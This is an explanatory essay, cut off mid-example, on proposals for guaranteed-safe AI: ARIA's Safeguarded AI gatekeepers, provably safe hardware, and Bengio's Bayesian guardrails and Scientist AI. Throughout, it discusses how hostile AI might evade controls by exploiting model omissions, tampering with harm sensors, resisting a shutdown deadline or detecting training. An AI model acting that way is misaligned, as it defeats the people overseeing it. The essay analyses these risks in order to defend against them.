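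A high level for the verifier cannot make up for a low level for another component. If developers proved a bound relative to a learned simulator that nobody could inspect, they would have little reason to believe the bound applied to the real world.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson complained that most supporters were promising failure rates of zero. Ammann replied that this was a false choice between complete certainty and rough estimates, because one can prove a risk is below 1 per cent without proving it is zero. Her answer is right about the 2024 paper, but Dickson's complaint better fits *Provably safe systems*, where Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible".

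A limit above zero may still be too high when someone is trying to cause the harm. If each attempt to misuse a machine has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To be useful against such an attacker, a guarantee would need ε to cover all the attempts together, with a far smaller limit for each one.

### One harm, one period, one model

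The engineers have proved that, in their model of the tank, the probability of an overflow within 24 hours is at most 0.00048. The result covers no other harm. A controller that left the drain open all day would meet the specification but empty the tank. Ammann suggests specifying performance separately, so that the system has to reach a useful state while avoiding the unsafe ones. People still have to decide which states are unsafe, and they may leave some out.

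The result also covers only one day. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the same calculation gives a bound of about 0.175, far above 0.001. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This lets engineers update the model as they learn more, but repeating the same proof every day would not reduce the risk over the year. To keep the yearly risk below 0.001, they would need a daily limit of about 0.0000027.

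The result also depends on the model. If a blocked drain makes the level rise more often than the model allows, the true distribution is outside K and the theorem does not apply. Supporters therefore want to monitor systems while they run. In the tank model, the chance that the level will become high five or more times in a day is less than one in 7,000, so an operator who saw this happen should suspect the model and switch to a backup. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but this one depends on the model, and monitoring can detect when the model is wrong.

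The theorem covers only what the controller does in the modelled tank. It would still be true if the AI that designed the controller wanted to flood the building, so it doesn't prove that the AI is good. Ammann writes that GS AI is meant to contain a highly advanced AI securely while people get useful information from it, not to change its goals or thoughts. She also limits the proposal to systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A superintelligence of the kind MIRI fears might well exceed that limit.

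Some supporters share MIRI's doubts about timing, though less strongly. When a reader of the 2023 list doubted that the necessary mathematics would be ready soon enough, Dalrymple replied that the criticism was basically correct and gave his own plan about a 30 per cent chance of working in time.

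## How was the UK's Safeguarded AI programme meant to work?

Dalrymple intended his plan as a stopgap. He would have preferred AI systems that people could trust as they would a person of good character, but he feared that someone would build AGI before anyone knew how to make such systems. In December 2022 he proposed instead using powerful AI under tight restrictions, mainly to build defences against uncontrolled AI systems. The defences would end what he called the acute risk period and give researchers time to solve alignment more fully.

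Dalrymple called his proposal the Open Agency Architecture. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had suggested that powerful AI could resemble an organisation, with many people and systems in separate roles, instead of a single agent with its own goals. Dalrymple took the name and many of the main ideas from Drexler, and later developed the proposal into ARIA's programme.

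### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple separated three tasks that a single AI system might otherwise combine: describing the world, planning and acting. People and AI systems would first build a world model and agree on what a plan had to achieve and avoid. A more powerful AI would then use the model to search for a plan, and people would examine the predicted results before letting any system carry it out. This resembles how MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns a model of a game and searches it for good moves, except that Dalrymple wanted people to understand every part of the model. The planning AI could be much more intelligent than its supervisors, or even hostile to them, as long as it could affect the world only through a plan they had checked.

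The proposal rested on several hypotheses. One, the scientific sufficiency hypothesis, is that researchers can train a world model that covers everything relevant to ending the acute risk period, and that a group of people can understand it as well as they understand existing science. In ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple stated a broader version as a core belief, that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on.

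The hypothesis would be false if the model had to leave out something important, or if a complete model was too large to understand or too slow to use. Dalrymple thought the model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reader with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry was much less hopeful, saying that simulating a cube of material one nanometre across could take days on hundreds of processor cores, and that researchers still could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. Modellers can use a larger credal set to cover whatever they cannot calculate, but this weakens the guarantee.

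Another reader asked how the model would deal with computers. Most software has undiscovered flaws, and a capable AI might exploit one. The modellers could insist on verified software throughout or treat every unfamiliar action as a possible attack. The second policy is safe, but it might forbid most of the useful things an AI could do with a computer.

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable conditions that an AI can meet and that make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. It would fail if the conditions missed some route to catastrophe or were so strict that no useful plan could meet them.

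The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that software can prove, mostly without human help, that a trained AI will meet the conditions in the model. By 2023, Dalrymple could cite formal methods that worked on neural networks with more than 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). But for AI agents that take a series of actions, the methods still worked only in simple environments. The hypothesis would fail if the calculations for a realistic environment took too long or gave bounds too loose to be useful.

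Dalrymple also needed a way to make the AI stop. He suggested training it with a reward that turned negative after a deadline. This would act as a shutdown timer, but it would not let people stop the AI at any moment. It would work only if the trained AI really had no goal of continuing its task past the deadline.

He expected people to discover that any of the main hypotheses was false before they deployed anything. This seems right for model checking, because no one would deploy the system without a proof. It is less clear for the other two, because a proof can succeed in a model that leaves out a danger, or against a specification that leaves out a harm, and people might discover the omission only when something went wrong.

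Soares doubted that Dalrymple's technical hopes would work out, but thought it unusual and valuable to have a plan that might be feasible if they did. He argued that if the method was sound, there should be a small example of it working, and Dalrymple agreed. About two years later, a supporter who had helped write a public explanation of the plan complained that there was still no such prototype.

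### From world model to working controller

ARIA published the first version of Dalrymple's programme thesis in February 2024. By then he had stopped using the name "Open Agency Architecture", though he still thought the description fitted. He had also made the task more manageable by having developers build a separate model for each application, rather than one model of everything relevant to human survival.

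Suppose an electricity grid operator wants an AI controller to decide when its batteries charge and discharge, without causing blackouts. Its engineers begin by building a model of the grid, the demand for power and the ways equipment can fail. AI assistants help by extracting data from spreadsheets and technical drawings and suggesting equations from scientific papers. The engineers and other affected people also agree on a safety specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. People review every change to the model or the specification before accepting it. Dalrymple wanted to limit the assistants at this stage to roughly human ability, though the AI used later could be far more capable. This limit is sensible because every later guarantee depends on the model and the specification.

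He also wanted models from different fields to be connected. For example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes electricity demand, so the grid engineers should be able to link their model to one written by epidemiologists. This required a common mathematical language that could replace many existing ones.

The next stage uses a highly capable AI that would be unsafe to release. Developers keep it in a secure facility, where it trains the battery controller and looks for a proof that the controller meets the specification. If the verifier finds a situation in which the controller fails, the developers add that situation to the training data and try again. In the April 2025 call for proposals, Dalrymple also described certificates showing that a solution was the only one to meet the requirements. One reason to want such a certificate is that if many solutions were acceptable, an untrustworthy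 AI could pick one that served its own purposes.

A formally verified proof checker then examines the certificate. If it accepts the proof, the company can install the controller, but the powerful AI stays in the facility. ARIA used "gatekeeper" to mean the combination of model, specification and verifying software that determines whether an AI system may operate.

The original thesis called for a proven bound on risk. By August 2024, Dalrymple had also allowed estimates that would approach the right answer as the computation continued, provided the method searched for worst cases. He was not sure that AI could find proofs for complicated systems, so this gave the programme a weaker alternative.

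Proving in advance that a controller is safe in every situation may also take too much computation. For such cases, Dalrymple suggested the black-box simplex architecture, which checks each action just before the controller takes it. The battery system would have a main controller designed to save money and a simple backup designed only to prevent blackouts. If the main controller proposes selling most of the stored power, the verifier checks whether the backup could still prevent a blackout afterwards, even if a power station failed. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the system blocks the action and hands control to the backup. The previous check has already established that the backup can prevent a blackout from the current state.

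The proof works like the invariant for a sorting routine. The backup can cope at the start, and no permitted action leaves it unable to cope, so it can always cope. In practice, the verifier may establish only that the backup is very likely to cope after each action, and the remaining risks add up. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 actions a year. For the sum of those risks to stay below 0.001 a year, engineers would need to keep the risk from each action below about two in a billion.

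The verifier can also be wrong about the backup if the world model is wrong. The plan therefore included a monitor that compares incoming data with the model and warns operators when the two don't match. Dalrymple wanted the backup to have stronger guarantees than the main controller, covering a wider variety of situations, so that it would be the safer choice in unusual conditions.

### Three technical areas

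Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas (TAs), each intended to answer a particular doubt:

- TA1, Scaffolding: nobody can write a mathematical definition of safety for a system that acts in the physical world.
- TA2, Machine Learning: even with such a specification, it would not be economically competitive to train an AI that provably meets it.
- TA3, Applications: even if developers could train such an AI, everyone would use ordinary AI instead.

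The calls for proposals gave these budgets and dates, which account for £53.9 million of the programme's £59 million:

| Area | Work | Planned funding | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 | Mathematical theory and a common language | Up to £3.5m in the first year | Specification of the language due September 2026 |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 | Software and user interfaces | £14.2m | June 2025 to late 2027 |
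| TA1.4 | Collective decisions about risk | £3.4m for the first phase | Up to 18 months |
| TA2 | AI for modelling, proof and training | £1m for developing proposals, then £18m | Main work in 2026 and 2027 |
| TA3 | Applications | £5.4m, then £8.4m | Late 2024 to end of 2027 |

Dalrymple expected to make 10 to 16 awards for the theory. The software teams would then turn the theory into working tools, including a checker that could handle several kinds of proof. In the February 2025 call, Dalrymple planned to review their work after 12 months and close any project with no viable way forward. TA1.4 covered who decides how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple chose six teams for it, with projects on law-following AI, public deliberation and ways of combining people's conflicting preferences about safety.

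The largest single award, £18 million for TA2, would go to one non-profit organisation in the UK, which had to find at least another £3.6 million elsewhere. ARIA said the programme team, including its scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, would support the work. Dalrymple excluded companies and universities from hosting the work directly, because he did not expect them to meet his requirements for governance and security. A method for training AI to meet any specification could also help someone with a harmful specification, so the organisation would keep its models and most of its methods secret. TA1, by contrast, would publish its software openly. ARIA later cancelled the TA2 award when the programme changed course.

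The timetable left little room for delay. The software teams were due to finish in August or September 2027, and the application teams had to deliver products or real pilot projects by the end of that year. The application teams would have had prototypes earlier, but only about four months with the finished tools.

Dalrymple originally meant to start the applications last. After feedback on the thesis, he moved them forward so the theorists would know what users needed. In the August 2024 call, he invited about ten teams to study possible uses and write simplified test problems by hand. ARIA would then choose two to four areas for full development. His examples included balancing electricity grids, adapting clinical trials as results came in, managing vaccine supply chains, controlling railway signals and running water systems. The minimum aim was a convincing demonstration in one narrow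 area, with better performance and reliability than existing methods. As a stretch goal, he wanted an operator to be using a safeguarded system in its real work by 2028.

The areas had to be ones where scientists already understood the main processes and where small measurement errors would not make predictions useless. The difficulty should come mostly from having "a lot of moving parts". Each area also needed an existing method for comparison, and full deployment had to be worth billions of pounds.

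These conditions are reasonable for a first demonstration, but they select problems for which good world models are most likely to exist. A successful grid controller would therefore be only weak evidence that people can model everything an AI might do to a society. It would be better evidence against the doubts about cost and adoption.

Verified software would have been easier still, because a program's specification often doesn't need a separate model of the outside world. Dalrymple left it out of the call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA wanted to change people's minds about what could be done.

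### Why would anyone agree to the restrictions?

A reliable grid controller does not stop someone else from releasing a dangerous AI. Dalrymple hoped more broadly that useful demonstrations would persuade scientists that guaranteed systems were a practical alternative. Governments and companies might then agree to use superhuman AI only through gatekeepers until they had built adequate defences against rogue AI.

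Dalrymple used a simple game to show when such an agreement would make sense. Two developers each choose either restricted AI, which operates only with guarantees, or unrestricted AI. Winning with unrestricted AI without an accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to both developers. He assumed that unrestricted AI had a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident, compared with 0.6 per cent for restricted AI. A restricted developer would have only a 5 per cent chance of beating an unrestricted one. If an unrestricted developer won without an accident, the loser would receive a tenth of the winner's value.

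The cost of restraint depends on how long it lasts. In Dalrymple's hopeful case, the restrictions last ten years, during which developers earn about 17 per cent of what unrestricted AI would earn. Because he discounted future income by about 5 per cent a year, those ten years account for roughly 40 per cent of all future value. Mutual restraint is therefore worth about 0.17 × 0.405 + 0.595, or 0.66. The full set of payoffs to one developer is:

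| | Rival chooses restricted AI | Rival chooses unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses restricted AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Developer chooses unrestricted AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The developer does better to accept the restrictions if the rival accepts them, because 0.66 is more than 0.51, and to refuse if the rival refuses. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, where both sides prefer to cooperate, but only if each is confident that the other will.

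Checkable certificates could provide some of that confidence. Dalrymple wanted TA1's tools to be open so that countries or companies could verify one another's systems against agreed rules. They might use zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing why, so that neither side had to disclose its AI. However, a certificate for one system does not show that its owner has no unrestricted system elsewhere.

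Dalrymple thought that in 2024 most people expected the restrictions to last 30 years and to allow only 3 per cent of the usual profits. With those figures, mutual restraint is worth about 0.23, less than the 0.28 from an unrestricted race, so neither side would want an agreement. He hoped a successful programme would lower the expected duration to 13 years and raise the expected share of profits to 6 per cent. If the rival showed restraint, restraint would then be worth about 0.53 and defection about 0.50. This narrow advantage disappears if the expected duration is 15 years.

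The result also depends heavily on the chance of an accident. Dalrymple used 50 per cent because he considered it the least confident assumption, not because he had evidence for it. In the hopeful case, if the chance is below about 34 per cent, each developer does better with unrestricted AI whatever the other does. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Developers who think an accident is unlikely would therefore have a reason to race even if the programme met all its technical goals. A successful grid controller would show that guaranteed AI is useful without showing how dangerous unrestricted AI is.

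### How much did Dalrymple concede to MIRI?

Dalrymple agreed with MIRI that researchers were unlikely to learn how to build a fully trustworthy AI before someone built AGI, and gave this as his reason for looking for something easier. He disagreed with MIRI about whether anything easier would be enough. MIRI concluded that governments should halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, while Dalrymple thought a technical stopgap had some chance of arriving in time.

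The evasion claim is more of a problem for Dalrymple. Soares had criticised Drexler's earlier proposal to divide AI into separate services, arguing that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. When someone raised this objection to the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple replied that it used the powerful AI in its planning stage, where formal specifications and model checking would keep the AI to the desired objective. He did not mind being accused of avoiding the central problem, if that problem was how to build an AI to which humanity could defer forever.

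A commenter answered that the central problem was more modest. To do something impressive in the real world, an AI has to understand things that people do not, and the problem is to build such an AI without being killed by it. Dalrymple replied that the world model would mostly organise existing science, and that the new ideas would come from engineering done inside it. This answers the charge that the plan leaves out the capable AI it needs, but it makes the plan depend heavily on the model and the specification, because a planner that is better at engineering than any human would also be better at finding what they had left out.

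Dalrymple's plan also depended on politics almost as much as MIRI's did. The median forecast in MIRI's 2023 poll was AGI in 2032, about five years after the programme was due to end. Developers could finish building the defences during the ten or more years of restrictions, but an agreement to restrict AI would have to be in force before anyone released a dangerous system. MIRI wanted a similar agreement without waiting for the demonstrations, and with no exception for superhuman AI behind a gatekeeper.

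## What other routes to a guarantee have been proposed?

Dalrymple's plan relies on people to write and audit a world model before a powerful AI uses it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro instead wanted to build proof checkers into dangerous machines, so the machines would do nothing without a valid proof. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wanted an AI to learn the world model from data and estimate how likely each action was to cause harm.

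### Machines that need a proof before they act

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that someone will eventually run hostile AI. When Meta gave academics access to one of its language models, the model leaked within a week. An anonymous hacker soon turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Careful training by the leading companies does nothing about such cases, so Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to limit what any AI could do in the world, whoever had built it. Their proposal combines three things:

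- Proof-carrying code: software that comes with its own proof, as in Necula's thesis.
- Provable contract: a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking for a proof or a cryptographic signature before each action.
- Provably compliant hardware: a device that operates only under a provable contract.

A chip of this kind would contain a proof checker and run only programs that come with a valid proof that they meet the chip's specification.

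Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety, so one working check could stop the attack. Critics dispute whether anyone could write the rule for the synthesiser. The proposal also includes meta-contracts for changing the rules, which could, for example, set out a voting procedure. The highest meta-contract might encode basic human values. Tegmark and Omohundro leave for later how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct" and suggest starting with properties that are easier to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

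Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the GPUs that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They note that control over chips could also slow the development of frontier AI. This is relevant to MIRI's evasion claim because Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal use was destroying the world's GPUs, and chips that ran only certified programs would achieve much the same thing without a powerful AI acting in the world. However, the chips already in use have no checker for certified programs, and every major manufacturer would have to add one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards, which would require an agreement much like the one MIRI wants.

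The hardware is also unfinished. Some existing chips detect tampering and delete their secret keys, but Tegmark and Omohundro list a general method for proving that a physical device complies with its contract as an open problem. Engineers would have to describe the device as a computation and bound the error in that description.

### From neural network to verified code

To produce proof-carrying code, someone has to discover a useful algorithm, write a specification, write the code and prove that it meets the specification. Neural networks were already better than people at discovering algorithms for some tasks, such as recognising images. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they considered the code and the proof the hard parts.

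They expected AI to make proofs easier to find by dividing them into shorter ones. A blind search for a 100-bit proof may have to try 2^100 strings, or about 10^30. If the prover can find a good halfway point and search for each 50-bit half separately, the total falls to about 2 × 10^15.

Tegmark and Omohundro did not expect most of the deployed programs to be neural networks, because a network's inner workings are too messy to verify easily. They argued that networks are mainly useful for learning. A small change to a network's numbers usually changes its performance only slightly, so training can improve it gradually, whereas a small change to ordinary code often breaks it. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently.

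Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. For example, developers might train a network to sort lists. A second AI would examine it, work out that it had learned quicksort, a standard sorting method, and write quicksort as ordinary code. A prover could then verify the code, and the developers would no longer need the network.

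Alternatively, an AI could write down what it had learned, much as physicists turned their intuitions about falling objects into equations. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that an AI might need to be at least as capable as AGI to do this for everything it knew. The method might then become available only after someone had built AGI, and they acknowledge that some researchers think that will be too late. MIRI makes a very similar claim about timing.

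The plan also assumes that the network's knowledge has a form that a proof can use. Every network is already a program that multiplies and adds stored numbers, so rewriting it in another programming language does not help by itself. The new version needs some structure like the invariant in quicksort, and it is much less clear that skill at translating poetry or judging character has such a structure. People who have these skills cannot fully explain them, and nobody has a formal specification of a good translation.

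### Does every safe system have a proof?

The title of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". Their first argument for this uses Gödel's completeness theorem. Gödel proved in 1929 that if a statement is true in every model of some first-order axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. A model is any structure, real or imaginary, that satisfies the axioms. First-order axioms can make general statements about individual objects but not about arbitrary sets of them.

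Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. In a 2024 online discussion, Omohundro argued more generally that the theorem ensures that any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof.

The theorem does not establish this, because a property can hold for an actual system without holding in every model of the axioms that describe it. Suppose engineers know only that a water tank's inlet delivers at most 10 litres a minute and that its drain can remove at least 8. The real drain can remove 12, so the real tank never overflows. But the same axioms are also true of a tank whose drain can remove only 9, and that tank could overflow. The engineers therefore cannot prove from these axioms that the real tank is safe, even though it is, because the axioms leave out its drain's actual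 capacity.

The engineers could measure the drain and add a stronger axiom. Every safety property that holds follows from some list of true axioms, because one can add the property itself to the list, but a proof that assumes its conclusion would be worthless. A useful proof starts from axioms that people have better reason to believe than the conclusion.

Even a complete description of a program may not be enough to prove what it will do. A program could search through every possible proof in standard set theory and open a valve if it finds a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the valve will never open, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that set theory cannot prove this. By the completeness theorem, there is then a model of the axioms in which the valve does open, after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary whole number. No real machine can reach that step,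 so even a superintelligence could not use it to open the valve.

Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this problem by noting that real computers have a finite number of states. Given an exact description of how a finite machine moves between states, one can list every state it can reach and check whether any are unsafe. This is correct, but the list may be impossibly long. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A safe machine may have a much shorter proof of safety, but the argument gives no reason to expect one.

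The theorem also does not show whether the axioms describe the world. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose views appear in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), pointed out that a proof based on current physics may lose relevance when physicists revise their theories.

Omohundro had a better argument that does not need the theorem. He argued that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so people will have to design them with explicit formal models. He said he was not claiming that formal methods could guarantee every property someone might want. His argument is persuasive for a password system under constant attack, but less so for a bridge or a medicine, where confidence comes largely from tests and experience.

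Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a hostile AI could fake evidence of safety but not a proof. However, the axioms of a proof about the physical world also rest on evidence, and a hostile AI might tamper with that too. At most, their arguments show that no other method offers a guarantee, which is all the abstract of their paper claims. The title, "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI", claims more, because people might be able to control AI without a guarantee.

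### Listening to the most worried theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bases its guarantee on a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Before an AI acts, each theory gives an estimate of the probability of harm. The average estimate could be far too low if few theories agree with the correct one, but the highest estimate can never be lower than the correct theory's. If the AI acts only when the highest estimate is within a set limit, the real risk is within that limit too.

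A committee with every conceivable theory on it would forbid everything, so the authors remove theories that fit the data badly. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior probability, which rises for theories that predicted the data well. The authors rank the theories by posterior and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at every time and for every action x:

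P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, theory) among the theories kept

The condition is that α is less than δp, where p is the prior probability of the true theory.

The proof uses a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average, as the tank's certificate did. Here, that quantity is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory, and it starts at 1/p. A positive supermartingale has at most a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, so the posterior of the true theory stays above δp with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the true theory always stays on the committee, because α is smaller than δp and the posteriors add up to at most 1.

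Suppose there are four theories about a tank, each with a prior of 0.25. After some data have come in, a controller proposes closing the drain for an hour:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of overflow if the drain closes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 |

For 80 per cent confidence, δ is 0.2 and α must be below 0.05. If the engineers choose 0.04, theory D is excluded and the bound is 0.2. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.0125. If they choose 0.012, theory D is included and the bound rises to 0.9, so requiring more confidence makes the guardrail much more cautious. The posterior-weighted average of the four estimates is only about 0.035.

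The paper also gives a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm gives a valid bound. But the result does not specify how much data is enough, and an AI's own actions usually change what it observes later.

The paper tests its guardrails in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever may or may not have each of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features increase the average reward, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 theories about which features are on the list. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but it ends early if a reward is too high, because the machine explodes. The player prefers levers with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. The paper compares this to a company whose profits conflict with safety.

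Over 10,000 games, the guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. Between these extremes, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average.

In this game, each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches about 0.001. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below about 0.00005. In practice, the bound held much more often than the theorem required. But when α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk from a lever with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, and the bound's good overall record came from less dangerous levers.

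Even a guardrail that knew the true theory failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed each action a 10 per cent risk, because taking that risk on all 25 turns gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

The guarantee depends most on the true theory being among the candidates. This is true by design in the game, but for an AI acting in society it would require a correct theory of everything relevant, including how people behave. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI praised in 2020, addresses the case where the true theory is not among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories with partial explanations, but list this as an open problem. Another open problem is that the bound depends on posteriors that computers can usually only approximate, and an AI might learn to exploit the approximation errors.

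Developers would not have to write a formal definition of harm, but they would need data about it, and an AI could disable the sensors that record harm. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the sensors record it. While the sensors work, the two fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, both will probably stay on the committee until the sensors first fail. That lets the guardrail block the first attempt at tampering, provided the theory about real harm treats tampering as harmful. After a successful attempt, the data would start to favour the wrong theory, the one about what the sensors record.

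### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) developed these ideas into a proposal for a whole AI system, called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and make predictions but have no goals of its own. People could use it for scientific research, as a guardrail for other AI systems and to help build more intelligent AI safely.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million more.

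*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which ARIA helped to fund, contains LawZero's most detailed argument for the system's safety. Today's language models learn first by imitating people, who have goals, and then from rewards for answers that users like. Bengio and colleagues think both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended, and they propose changing both.

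Bengio and colleagues would separate facts from claims in the training data to avoid imitation. If someone writes on a website that a drug cures colds, the data would record only that the person wrote this. The predictor would have to estimate separately whether the drug works, and use its estimate to help explain why people make the claim. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualization. They state what it has to achieve but do not yet give an algorithm for it.

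Bengio and colleagues would also train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after it answers. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, might cause customers to withdraw their money and make the bank fail. If the predictor were rewarded when its forecasts came true, it could learn to cause the events it forecast. With a fixed dataset, it would gain nothing by doing so. They call this property consequence-invariance.

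A separate guardrail would use the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a defined harm, compared with giving no answer, and would withhold the answer if the increase reached a limit. This is closer to using the committee's weighted average estimate than its highest one, although Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin.

They define a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen amount. Their main theorem is:

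P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R and C both depend on grouping all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. If at most one in a billion predictors in each group is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

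The proof takes only a few lines, because the theorem assumes that C is finite and does not specify the value of C or R. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each misjudgment had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

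Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a network uses the same stored numbers to answer every question, so a single fault, such as underestimating the danger of gradual persuasion, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Measuring R among predictors that score well would be especially hard, since an untrained network almost never scores well.

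The theorem measures risk by what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data, so it does not cover dangers the data do not reveal. People must also define the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition good enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, though they think their guardrail can work with a less perfect one. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its case rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

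The safety case also excludes deliberate misuse and any agent that developers build on top of the predictor. This leaves much of MIRI's evasion claim unanswered, because a predictor that only answers questions does not stop anyone from building a dangerous agent. An agent that uses the predictor would need its own safety case, and LawZero is now working on such agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a related objection to the guardrail, that it cannot reliably block every harmful request if it is weaker than the AI it guards, and that if it is equally capable, there is little reason to use the untrusted AI.

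Bengio and colleagues leave experimental tests of their main assumptions to future work. LawZero's *Research* page describes its experiments on existing language models. Its researchers disturbed the internal signals of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence perfectly. Since developers use some of the same disturbances in training, the researchers suggest that a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This is another reason to distrust good behaviour during training, but the experiments do not test whether Scientist AI would be safe.

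### What each route must assume

All three proposals need more than a valid proof:

| Proposal | What people must supply | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Provably safe systems | A formal rule for each dangerous machine and an accurate description of its hardware | Attackers cannot get round the hardware or use machines without a checker |
| Bayesian oracle | Data about harm and a set of candidate theories | The true theory is in the set, and computers can estimate the posteriors well enough |
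| Scientist AI | A definition of harm and data that separate facts from claims | Dangerous predictors are rare, training does not favour them, and the data reveal the relevant dangers |

Tegmark and Omohundro keep the proof simple to check but leave people to write the rules. Bengio's approach has a learning system do much of that work. The system could cover far more of the world than people could describe by hand, but what it learned would be harder to audit.

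*AI and World Models* (2026) suggests that if Scientist AI is feasible, developers could also build an "Engineer AI" that designs devices and proves them safe enough to use. Conventional software would check the proofs, which would still depend on a world model.

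## Can a proof about a model tell us what will happen in the world?

Dalrymple's gatekeepers, Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts and Bengio's guardrails all depend on some description of the world, and critics of GS AI object mainly to this dependence. They argue that a proof applies only to the description, that every description of the physical world leaves something out, and that a capable adversary will look for the omissions.

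Supporters accept that proofs are about descriptions of the world and that these descriptions are incomplete. Albert Einstein made much the same point in a 1921 lecture, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, when he said of the laws of mathematics that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". The objection becomes serious when there is an adversary, because an omission that would cause one accident in a century of ordinary use may cause one on the first day if the adversary can find and exploit it.

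### How Rowhammer works

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the objection with Rowhammer, an attack on ordinary computer memory. Suppose a chip has three neighbouring memory cells, numbered 1 to 3. An untrusted program may write to cells 1 and 3, but cell 2 holds a record of what the program is allowed to do. An engineer studies the circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors, and proves that the program can never write to cell 2. The attack then works as follows:

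1. The program writes to cells 1 and 3 over and over, as fast as it can. The rules permit every one of these writes.
2. Each write slightly disturbs the electric charge that stores the bit in cell 2.
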